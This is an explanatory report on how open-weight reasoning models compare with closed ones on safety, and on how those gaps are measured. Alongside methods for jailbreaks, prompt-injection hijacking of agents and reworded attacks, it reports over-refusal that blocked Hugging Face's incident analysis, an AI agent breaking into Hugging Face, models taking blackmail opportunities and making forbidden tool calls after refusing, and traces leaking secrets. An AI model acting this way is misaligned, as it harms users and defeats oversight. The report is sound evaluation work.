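# Low-cost open-weight reasoning models: their safety gaps and the cost of safeguards

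## Open-weight reasoning models and where their safeguards sit

An open-weight reasoning model is an AI language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Many of the best known come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. People choose them because they are capable and adaptable, and often because they are cheap. Tests often find that they refuse fewer harmful requests than the leading closed models, or are easier to pressure into complying. How much that matters to someone running one depends partly on where the safeguards are, because some are in the file people download, while others run on the developer's servers and aren't included in the download.

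A model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine what the model writes in response to an input. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, so customers send text to the company's servers through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software call the model). *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone can run an open-weight model outside the developer's app or API and adapt it to new uses. Many people loosely call such models "open source", although the developers seldom publish the training data or code. Licences also differ.

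The current line of models began in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. The chipmaker Nvidia soon suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, and by September people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Competitors followed, including Baidu, which released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models that June although its chief executive had praised closed models. In November 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the most capable Chinese model at the time, though behind the leading American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached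 Moonshot's API on 23 October and became downloadable on 4 November. By Moonshot's figures, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, just under the 66.4% of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports.

### How a developer makes one

R1 is a useful example because DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the first stage, pre-training, DeepSeek trained a base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text, each about three or four characters of English) from web pages and e-books. The base model learns to predict what comes next in a text and picks up a great deal of knowledge, some of which could do harm. Learning to predict text does not by itself teach the model to refuse requests.

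Next comes reasoning training. DeepSeek gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check, and had it attempt each one 16 times. Every attempt earned a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for keeping to a set format. The training then compared each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

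Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, with this method alone, giving it no human-written solutions to copy. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer as it came to check and revise its own work. The text the model writes while working towards its final answer is called the reasoning trace. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on the content of the trace.

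R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek added conversational examples, another round of reinforcement learning and a round of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Safety training came in the last round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe and used them to train a reward model, a second model that scored both R1's reasoning trace and its final answer. DeepSeek used the general prompts, including the safety ones, only in the final 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer training against reward models tended to teach R1 to earn high scores while lowering the quality of its responses.

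This produces a model-level safeguard, which is a tendency to refuse or answer cautiously, stored in the same weights as the model's mathematical ability. Anyone who downloads R1 gets this safeguard too. Developers can also build a safeguard into the weights by leaving out some training data. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model solves 81% of the problems in one of Moonshot's hacking tests, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction.

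### One harmful request, by two routes

Suppose someone asks a closed service for a working program that steals bank passwords. The company may already have limited or banned their account. If not, an input filter, usually a separate and smaller model, can block the request before it reaches the main model, whose training should lead it to refuse. If the main model complies anyway, an output filter can catch the answer. The company can also keep records and ban the account later, even if the request succeeded. Services differ in which of these safeguards they use and how strictly. All of them except the trained refusal are system-level safeguards, meaning they are part of the service rather than the main model.

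Providers of hosted models also monitor how they are used and can cut off access, though this can be slow. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, an independent test of that model, Agarwal (2026) describes sending biology test questions through OpenAI's API on 6 August and finding on 8 August that OpenAI had revoked the key for "prohibitive biological use". The service had kept answering in the meantime. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then used its findings to strengthen its safeguards.

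Developers of open models also build filters for their own services. On DeepSeek's official service for R1, software checks each query against a list of sensitive keywords. When it finds a match, it sends the whole exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven written safety standards, and the service withdraws the answer if V3 finds a violation. In DeepSeek's test on 1,120 questions about risky subjects, in Chinese and English, the filter reduced the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%.

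If someone sends the same request to a downloaded copy of R1, DeepSeek has no account to ban and receives no log. The keyword list and the V3 reviewer remain at DeepSeek, so the trained refusal is the only layer left and the 25.2% figure applies. DeepSeek cannot repair the copy either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts, including limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model, and points out that the developer loses each of these powers over every copy that leaves. Developers can train both open and closed models to refuse, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that users can remove such training much more easily when they hold the weights.

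A service can hide a reasoning model's trace, but anyone running the weights can read all of it. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, DeepSeek gave R1 without its filter a safety score of 58% when judging only the final answer and 35% when judging the trace as well. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak result largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so the scores are a poor measure of how dangerous the traces are, but they do show that a trace can contain material the final answer leaves out.

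### When the filter stops the wrong person

Filters also block requests from people with good reasons for asking. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a harmless request, and it can come from the model's training or from the system around it. In DeepSeek's test, the filter that cut unsafe answers also raised rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%. Not all of those were over-refusals, since the questions were all on sensitive subjects, but DeepSeek prefers a safe answer with a warning to a rejection.

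A clearer case came in July 2026, when Hugging Face, the platform where most developers publish open weights, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own internal research models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face first tried to analyze the evidence with leading models behind commercial APIs, which refused because it contained real attack commands. The staff then finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. Hugging Face concluded that hosted systems should keep their safeguards, but that a vetted self-hosted model should be ready for work they reject.

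### Who controls what

An organisation can use an open model by calling the developer's service, renting the model from a third-party host, or running the weights on machines it controls. The weights may be identical in all three cases, but a different party controls the safeguards in each.

| Way of use | Refusals trained into the weights | Filters on the service | Accounts and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
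| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Third-party host | Developer trains them; host can alter them | Host | Host |
| Self-hosting | Developer trains them; deployer can alter them | Deployer | Deployer |

The difference between the first two rows can be large. Agarwal tested Kimi K3 with harmless and unsafe prompts on Moonshot's service, which ran Moonshot's filter, and on Together, which hosted the official weights without such a filter. Moonshot's service refused 70% of the harmless prompts and 98% of the unsafe ones, compared with 4% and 86.5% on Together. Reasoning was on at Moonshot and off at Together, so the filter may not account for the whole difference. But most of the harmless prompts on Moonshot's service returned empty replies, which looks much more like a filter cutting off the exchange than the model declining.

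With self-hosting, the deployer (the organisation that puts the model to use) has no filter until it installs one. DeepSeek recommends that developers who build services on R1 add a review system like its own, with safety standards that suit their purposes. The deployer also decides what the model can access. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, as saying that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions and whether it works inside an isolated computing environment. A deployer can restrict the model's permissions, isolate it and add its own filters on any of the three routes.

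One advantage of self-hosting is that the model changes only when its owner changes it. When DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash in September, it retired V4-Flash and redirected requests under the old name to the new model. A customer who had tested V4-Flash for safety was then using a different model. Yotta Labs (2026) reports that DeepSeek announced the same change for the larger V4-Pro but reversed the plan before it took effect.

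### Cheap and open are different things

Open-weight models tend to cost less than closed ones, but not consistently enough to treat "open-weight" and "low-cost" as synonyms, as people often do. Developers charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, costs $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output at off-peak hours and double that at peak, according to DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, by 80% at the end of July 2026, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Luna has since cost $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, so during the seven peak hours of each weekday it is cheaper than V4.1-Flash on input and costs the same on output. Kimi K3.1 Pro, also open, costs $2 for input, ten times Luna's price, and $10 for output, according to Exame's *Kimi K3.1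 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026). The older Kimi K3 costs $3 and $15.

Per-token prices can mislead for reasoning models because the reasoning trace also counts as output, so longer reasoning raises the bill. In *Kimi K3 released*, ndurner cites a small drawing test in which the same request cost 25 cents on Kimi K3 at maximum reasoning effort. On GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, it cost about 11 cents at medium effort and 49 cents at maximum. One request proves little about the two models in general, but the cost on Sol alone varied more than fourfold between effort settings.

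A deployer who downloads the weights avoids the developer's fee but has to pay for the machines. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists a Dell data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips as the hardware for it. Renting from a third party is not always cheaper than using the developer's service. Doubleword, one such host, charges the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot for immediate answers, and half that for jobs that can wait a day. DeepSeek used R1's output to train six smaller models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the smallest needs only an ordinary laptop.

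## What a safety gap is and how it is measured

A safety gap is the difference in how well the safeguards of two models or services perform in the same test. If one model complies with 10% of a set of harmful requests and another with 40%, the gap on that set is 30 percentage points. Using different requests or a different grader, or putting a filter in front of one of the models, can change the gap several-fold.

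Some researchers define the term differently. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines it as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. The two measures can give very different results. A model that had never learned to refuse would have no gap in FAR.AI's sense, because it would have no safeguards to remove, yet it would compare very badly with a model that refuses well. FAR.AI's measure helps in judging what dangerous capabilities a release could make available, but someone choosing between two models needs the comparison between them.

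### Refusing, resisting and acting

People use "it refuses harmful requests" to mean three different things, so two models can differ in more than one way. Plain refusal is the share of openly harmful requests that a model declines when nobody is trying to trick it. Refusal under adversarial pressure is the share it declines when someone is trying to defeat its safeguards. Testers usually report the share of attempts that succeed instead, called the attack success rate. Harmful tool use is how often a model with access to tools, such as a payment system or a database, carries out a harmful task, which may take many steps.

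A model can do well on plain refusal and badly on tool use. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets that put the same request to a model as ordinary chat and again with tools available. The tools could send a wire transfer, fetch a patient's record or change a student's grade, among other things. A fixed rule for each tool flagged forbidden calls, such as a transaction without the required approval. The researchers then took only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and calculated:

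divergence = refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests refused in chat

Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat. When given tools, it made an unsafe tool call on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat. Differences in wording may explain some of these unsafe calls, since the tool versions of the prompts named particular tools and the chat versions didn't. Adding safety reminders to the model's standing instructions reduced the 52% rate to 39%.

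Cohere's Command R 7B had the lowest divergence of the five models, 10%, but it was not careful. It used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also tended not to use tools for harmless requests.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale, in 17,420 tests of six stronger models. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden call in 80% of the harmful scenarios, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Those five were the closed American models GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast and the open-weight models DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7. Kimi's 30% was nearly the same as GPT-5.2's 31%. Claude scored higher mostly because it more often used no tools at all. In exchanges where a model used at least one tool, all six scored between 11% and 24%.

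Some models also refused a request and acted on it in the same exchange. When instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden tool call in 79% of the cases where its final answer was a refusal. Anyone reading only the final answers would have counted those cases as successful refusals.

The same split can appear in longer tasks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but did not refuse any of ten longer exploit-development tasks, which were not framed as openly malicious.

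A model may also fail to act because it can't. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model declines because the request is harmful or disallowed. A reply that the model has no access to the payment system isn't a refusal, and the model may well make the payment once it has access.

An attack success rate depends on how many attempts the testers make at each request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31% against the same model. The higher figure came from generating 392 responses to each request and judging the most promising one, while the lower came from a single response. If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a request on each try, the chance that it complies at least once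 in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. A difference in success rates between two models is therefore weak evidence of a safety gap if the testers made many more attempts per request on one of them.

### The Superagent study

One result that looks widely applicable comes from *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra*, published in July 2026 by Ubicloud, which sells cloud hosting. Ubicloud commissioned the study from Superagent, which compared Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models: Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

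It scored them on five dimensions: refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals), resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), protecting confidential data, and staying faithful to source documents. Each dimension counted equally towards a score from 0 to 100, where higher scores are safer.

Superagent began with public benchmarks, on which Kimi and Nemotron came within 1.4 points of Claude. It then turned to adaptive testing. An AI agent running on GLM-5.2 looked at each model's benchmark results, came up with attacks, tried them and changed its approach when they failed. It inspected the reasoning trace as well as the answer. A failure counted only if it happened again on a second run, survived a review that tried to dismiss it and passed a last check on whether it was worth reporting. For each dimension,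 the score was:

adaptive score = 100 × (1 − confirmed failures ÷ attacks tried)

| Model | Standard score | Adaptive score | Confirmed failures | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 | 5–20% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 | 31–54% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 | 37–61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 | 51–74% |

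We calculated the intervals in the last column from Superagent's counts using Wilson's method, a standard way to work out which true rates are compatible with a small sample.

Each model faced only about 12 attacks per dimension. Kimi failed 6 of 12 on harmful requests, which is compatible with a true failure rate of roughly 25% to 75%. Claude failed 1 of 12, which is compatible with about 1% to 35%. Those ranges overlap, so the results on that dimension alone are not enough to conclude that Kimi is worse. Cartagena and Teixeira ran about 756 trials for each model under each set of instructions, which narrowed the range around DeepSeek V3.2's 21% result to 18% to 24%. Their whole experiment cost about $120 in API fees.

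When the dimensions are added together, Claude's interval is well below all the others, so chance is a poor explanation for its lead over the open models. The order among the open models is much less certain. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every attack as independent, whereas the agent chose each attack based on how the previous one had gone.

The total also combines largely unrelated abilities, such as staying faithful to a source document and refusing harmful requests. On the harmful-request and jailbreak dimensions alone, Claude failed 2 of 24 attacks, Nemotron 10, Kimi 11 and DeepSeek 18. Claude still ranks first, but Nemotron ranks ahead of Kimi, the reverse of their order in the total.

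Superagent's own figures don't support its claim that the open models' scores fell far more than Claude's on every dimension. DeepSeek's score for prompt injection fell only from 59.0 to 58.3, while Claude's fell from 100 to 75. Kimi's score for faithfulness to sources fell about as little as Claude's. Subtracting one score from the other to measure a model's decline is also doubtful, because one is a pass rate on fixed questions and the other depends on which attacks an agent generated.

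The standard scores also have weaknesses. Half of the prompt-injection score came from only ten scenarios. DeepSeek failed eight of them, which lowered its overall score by about 8 points, roughly half the gap between it and Kimi.

Using GLM-5.2 as the attacker against every model kept the conditions equal, but it also made the results depend on what GLM-5.2 is good at. A stronger attacker would probably find more failures in all four models, but the study doesn't show whether the gap would widen or narrow. Superagent also used Claude Code to help run and write up the study, and Claude Code was running Opus 4.8, one of the models under test. That matters most if Opus 4.8 helped to judge the results, because language models can favour their own output.

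The sponsor's interest is less clear. A hosting company gains little from bad news about models its customers might want to run. But the study ends by recommending a guardrail built for the particular model and presents building such guardrails as a possible next step, which makes the bad news more useful commercially. The counts still support the claim that Claude's service resisted this attacker much better, though they don't establish the precise size of the gap.

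### Questions the models may have seen

The public benchmarks showed little difference between Claude, Kimi and Nemotron, possibly because the models had already been trained on the questions. Anyone can download the questions, so they can end up in training data, and developers can tune a model until it refuses them. A high score may then show little more than that the model refuses those particular questions.

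Scores on such tests have also clustered near the maximum. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found average scores of 99% or more on widely used safety tests in one collection and 97.5% in another. They compared these results with those from new harmful prompts, which they generated from a database of real AI incidents. On the new prompts, the share of safe responses in Google's Gemma 3 family fell from 93.8% for the smallest model to 85.5% for the largest, whereas the public tests had shown a difference of only 1.1 points.

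Rewording can have a much larger effect. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) rewrote harmful tasks from an established safety test in styles borrowed from the humanities, keeping the intent. Across 31 leading models, the attack success rate was 3.84% for the original prompts and 55.75% overall for the rewritten ones.

Filters can have the same problem. Qwen3Guard-8B, a model that screens requests for harmful content, was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on 145 unpublished prompts than on 1,300 public ones, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

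The new prompts were usually harder than the public ones, so memorised questions may not explain the whole drop. In the Qwen3Guard test, the public prompts were explicit, while the purpose of the unpublished ones was hidden in context. Deniz and colleagues selected prompts that many models failed and that distinguished between models. A drop can therefore come from training on the test, a safeguard that recognises only familiar wording, or harder prompts. Deployers have reason to worry about the first two, since real users won't stick to the benchmark's phrasing.

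Some public test questions measure safety poorly even if no model has seen them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly lead to a breach of OpenAI's policy if answered. Counting such prompts as harmful makes models that answer them look unsafe and rewards over-refusal.

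Averaging tests that measure different things can distort a safety ranking as much as bad questions can. Deniz and colleagues ranked 24 models on nine public safety tests and on the fresh prompts, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was −0.016 for all nine tests together. It rose to 0.670 after removing two tests that checked for offensive language in a model's output rather than refusal of harmful requests.

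Most safety tests also treat every failure alike. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. The risk also depends on how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful or toxic ones (95.1%). But after adjusting for how common each kind is in real conversations, Yu and colleagues estimated about one unrefused request per 100,000 for self-harm and seven for hateful content.

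### Harmful content that graders miss

Many graders read only the final answer and ignore the trace, and *HarmThoughts* (2026) notes that safety evaluations still focus largely on final responses. This choice can greatly affect the result, since R1 scored much lower when DeepSeek counted both the answer and the trace.

In one of Superagent's tests, the instructions given to DeepSeek V4 Pro contained a made-up password and a rule against revealing it in the final answer. The answer was a harmless status message, but the reasoning trace, which the same API returned, contained the whole password. In another test, Nemotron refused a request for a dangerous chemical synthesis but worked through the chemistry in its trace. Claude also had a partial leak of this kind. A grader that checked only the final answers would have passed all of these responses.

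Whether such a leak does harm depends on who can read the trace. Some services show it to users, and software built around a model may log it or pass it to another program. If the trace stays hidden and nobody stores it, the password hasn't reached anyone. Comparisons between models also need to account for how much of the trace each provider shows, since graders have less text to check when a provider shortens or withholds it.

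Superagent switched from fixed questions to adaptive attacks and from grading answers to grading traces at the same time, and its published totals don't separate the effects of the two changes. Some of the 35 to 44 points that the open models lost may therefore come from the stricter grading, in which case the same grading would have lowered their scores on the ordinary benchmark questions too.

Checking the traces with an automatic guardrail model is not enough either. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,000 sets of prompts, traces and answers from two small open-weight models and from copies of both that had been altered so they no longer refused. It labelled 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers unsafe. The totals are close partly because half the models were altered, but in some cases the trace was unsafe and the answer wasn't. *TRACE* then tested 18 guardrail models,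 and 14 of them did best on prompts, worse on answers and worst on traces. Meta's LlamaGuard-4 scored 62.9 on answers but 50.7 on traces, on a 100-point measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. The best performer, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, lost only about two points.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for safe behaviour. The trace should identify whether a request is malicious, neither the trace nor the answer should contain harmful material, and the two should agree. The password and chemistry cases above would fail this standard.

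A grader can also create a gap where none exists, if it makes different mistakes with different models. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the arithmetic:

measured rate = (share of real failures caught × true failure rate) + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true failure rate))

A grader can be equally accurate on two equally safe models and still produce a gap between them. For example, two models might each fail half the time, with a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. If the grader catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers, the measured failure rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe answers, the measured rate is 60%, which is 14 points higher. Grader errors can differ between models in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which graders often mistook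 one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. Checking a sample of the grades by hand, separately for each model, would reveal such errors.

### Bare weights against a filtered service

Many comparisons test an open model with no filter against a closed model with several. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding filters, and used the American models through their public services with filters on. CAISI chose this setup because it matches how people would use each model. This is a fair way to measure the protection a user gets by default, but it can't show which developer did better at training its model to refuse.

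Superagent's comparison has a milder version of the problem. It used the developers' own services for Kimi and DeepSeek and a third-party host for Nemotron. It excluded any prompt that a provider blocked before it reached the model, but filters on the models' output could still have affected the results. Superagent suspects that Anthropic's filters explain most of Claude's lead, but acknowledges that it did not measure the cause.

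Agarwal's tests of Kimi K3 suggest how much the setup can matter. In a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, K3 took it in 4% of runs on Moonshot's filtered service and in 22% to 26% on Together's unfiltered one, depending on the grader. When asked to persuade people of ideas that would undermine human control, it tried in 7% of cases on Moonshot and 95% on Together. As in Agarwal's refusal tests, the reasoning setting also differed, so the differences can't all be attributed to the filter. But both services ran the same published weights, and the differences between them are as large as many that people report between rival models.

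Filters can also distort other results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 26.4% on Agarwal's biology questions because a filter blocked 757 of the 1,273. The model scored 65.1% on the rest.

The cleanest comparison would test each model with and without a filter, keeping everything else the same, including the reasoning setting. Outsiders can seldom switch off a closed company's filters, although CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with those filters disabled when it measured their capabilities. Anyone can run both tests on an open model, first using the weights alone and then repeating the same requests with a filter in front.

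## How large the gap is in current models

The strongest recent open-weight models refuse most openly malicious requests, as the leading closed models do. The gap is wider on sensitive biology questions, on long technical tasks where nobody mentions a harmful purpose, and, in most tests, when someone tries to bypass the safeguards. A single percentage can't summarize these differences, and results vary so much between developers that a deployer can learn little about a particular model from an average for "open models".

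### DeepSeek in 2025

The gap used to be much easier to see. In September 2025 CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The original R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed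 Study*.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, so DeepSeek's own filter did not affect these results. The American group included gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights are also public. The comparison was therefore between American and Chinese developers, and we can't use it to measure how much openness contributed to the gap.

The US government had an interest in the outcome, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". But the difference between 94% and 8% is much too large to be explained by how the results were presented.

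### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026 by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), did much better. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI ran four kinds of safety and security tests on it.

| Test | Design | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, one message each | Refused most, with or without a public jailbreak |
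| Sensitive biology questions | Private set, graded for compliance and detail | Answered more than the US models and fewer than other Chinese models |
| Exploit development | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Refused none |
| Agent hijacking | 31 public attacks, then an automated search for new ones | No public attack worked; resisted new ones longer than other open models but not as long as closed US models |

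The 30 hacking requests covered planning an attack, writing malicious code, sabotage and getting past common defences. CAISI gave each one a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because a model could reasonably help with the many kinds of hacking work that are legitimate. It sent the requests unchanged, then repeated them with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. It also checked how much relevant detail each response contained, since a model can agree to help and then write nothing useful. With GLM-5.2, the best jailbreak tended to make the responses less detailed.

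That is far from R1-0528's 94%, although the two evaluations may have used different requests and jailbreaks. Thirty requests is also a small sample. By Wilson's method, a model that complied with three of them could have a true compliance rate anywhere from about 3% to 26%. A test of this size can distinguish a model that refuses most requests from one that refuses almost none, but it is a poor way to rank models that all refuse most of them.

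GLM-5.2 did worse on biology, where it answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI graded willingness and detail here but not accuracy, so some of the answers may have been wrong. The American models also had their filters on, and Agarwal's biology test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests that this could account for much of the gap.

In the exploit-development tasks, CAISI gave the model a version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. The model had to build the most powerful exploit it could, meaning a program that takes advantage of the flaw. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused, though with only ten tasks its true refusal rate could be as high as about 28%. Whether a model should refuse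 these tasks is debatable. Nothing in them was openly malicious, and security teams do this kind of work to find out how serious a flaw is, but someone planning a real attack could make the same request in the same words.

GLM-5.2's best result is on the hijacking test, which matters a great deal to deployers because the user has done nothing wrong. CAISI had each model work as an office assistant with simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained an attacker's instructions. The test combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions. For each combination, CAISI chose the public attack that worked best on one set of cases and measured it on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

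CAISI then had an automated system write and test new attacks one after another. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models. This test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, which may be why CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than the other open models.

### Why SaferAI saw no refusals

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also tested GLM-5.2 and got a result that seems to contradict CAISI's. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

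Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the two organisations framed their tasks. CAISI wrote its 30 hacking requests to sound malicious, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. When CAISI gave it technical tasks without that framing, it refused none, as in SaferAI's test. The biology results may differ for the same reason, if CAISI's "sensitive" questions were closer to obvious harm than SaferAI's dual-use tasks. If this explanation is right, GLM-5.2 has learned to recognise a stated bad purpose much better than it has learned to recognise tasks that are dangerous in themselves.

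Differences in how each organisation ran the model are a less likely explanation. CAISI ran the downloaded weights with no added filter, so the refusals it recorded came from the model's own training. If SaferAI used Z.ai's hosted service, any filter there could only have added refusals, and SaferAI saw none. A different host or different settings could have had some effect, but it would have to be large to explain the different results.

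Filters matter more for Claude's results, because some of the refusals may have come from Anthropic's filters rather than from Opus 4.7 itself. Those refusals also hindered legitimate safety research, much as similar refusals did when Hugging Face investigated its break-in.

### The same request with a different reason

A July 2026 pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, measured how a user's stated purpose affects models' responses to requests for help with terrorist activity. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each request came in three versions: the user announced a wish to cause harm, stated no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. Each test used a single message, with no jailbreak and no second try after a refusal.

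The models complied with 17% of requests from users who said they wanted to cause harm. When the user claimed to be a researcher and the technical content stayed the same, they complied with 42%.

Those averages include two models that someone had deliberately altered to remove their refusals, and which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts and these two complied equally often whatever the stated reason, the other 25 complied with about 11% of the openly harmful requests and 38% of the supposed researcher's. Excluding the altered models lowers both rates but slightly widens the gap between them, from 25 to 27 percentage points.

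Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so a safeguard that depends this heavily on the stated reason won't stop many people who are willing to lie. But some users really are researchers, and a model trained to ignore the stated reason would have to refuse them too or give everyone the same help.

Compliance also depended on the subject of the request. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Developers seem to have focused safety training on the most obvious dangers. CAISI and SaferAI found the same weakness with technical tasks, and it affects more than one developer.

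The models fully refused 57% of requests. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. A grader that looked for a warning or an apology at the start of the response could easily mistake these answers for refusals.

### Differences between developers

Four closed models are too few to support a general comparison with 23 open ones, and the pilot's safety ranking didn't separate the two groups. The safest models were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax ranked close behind.

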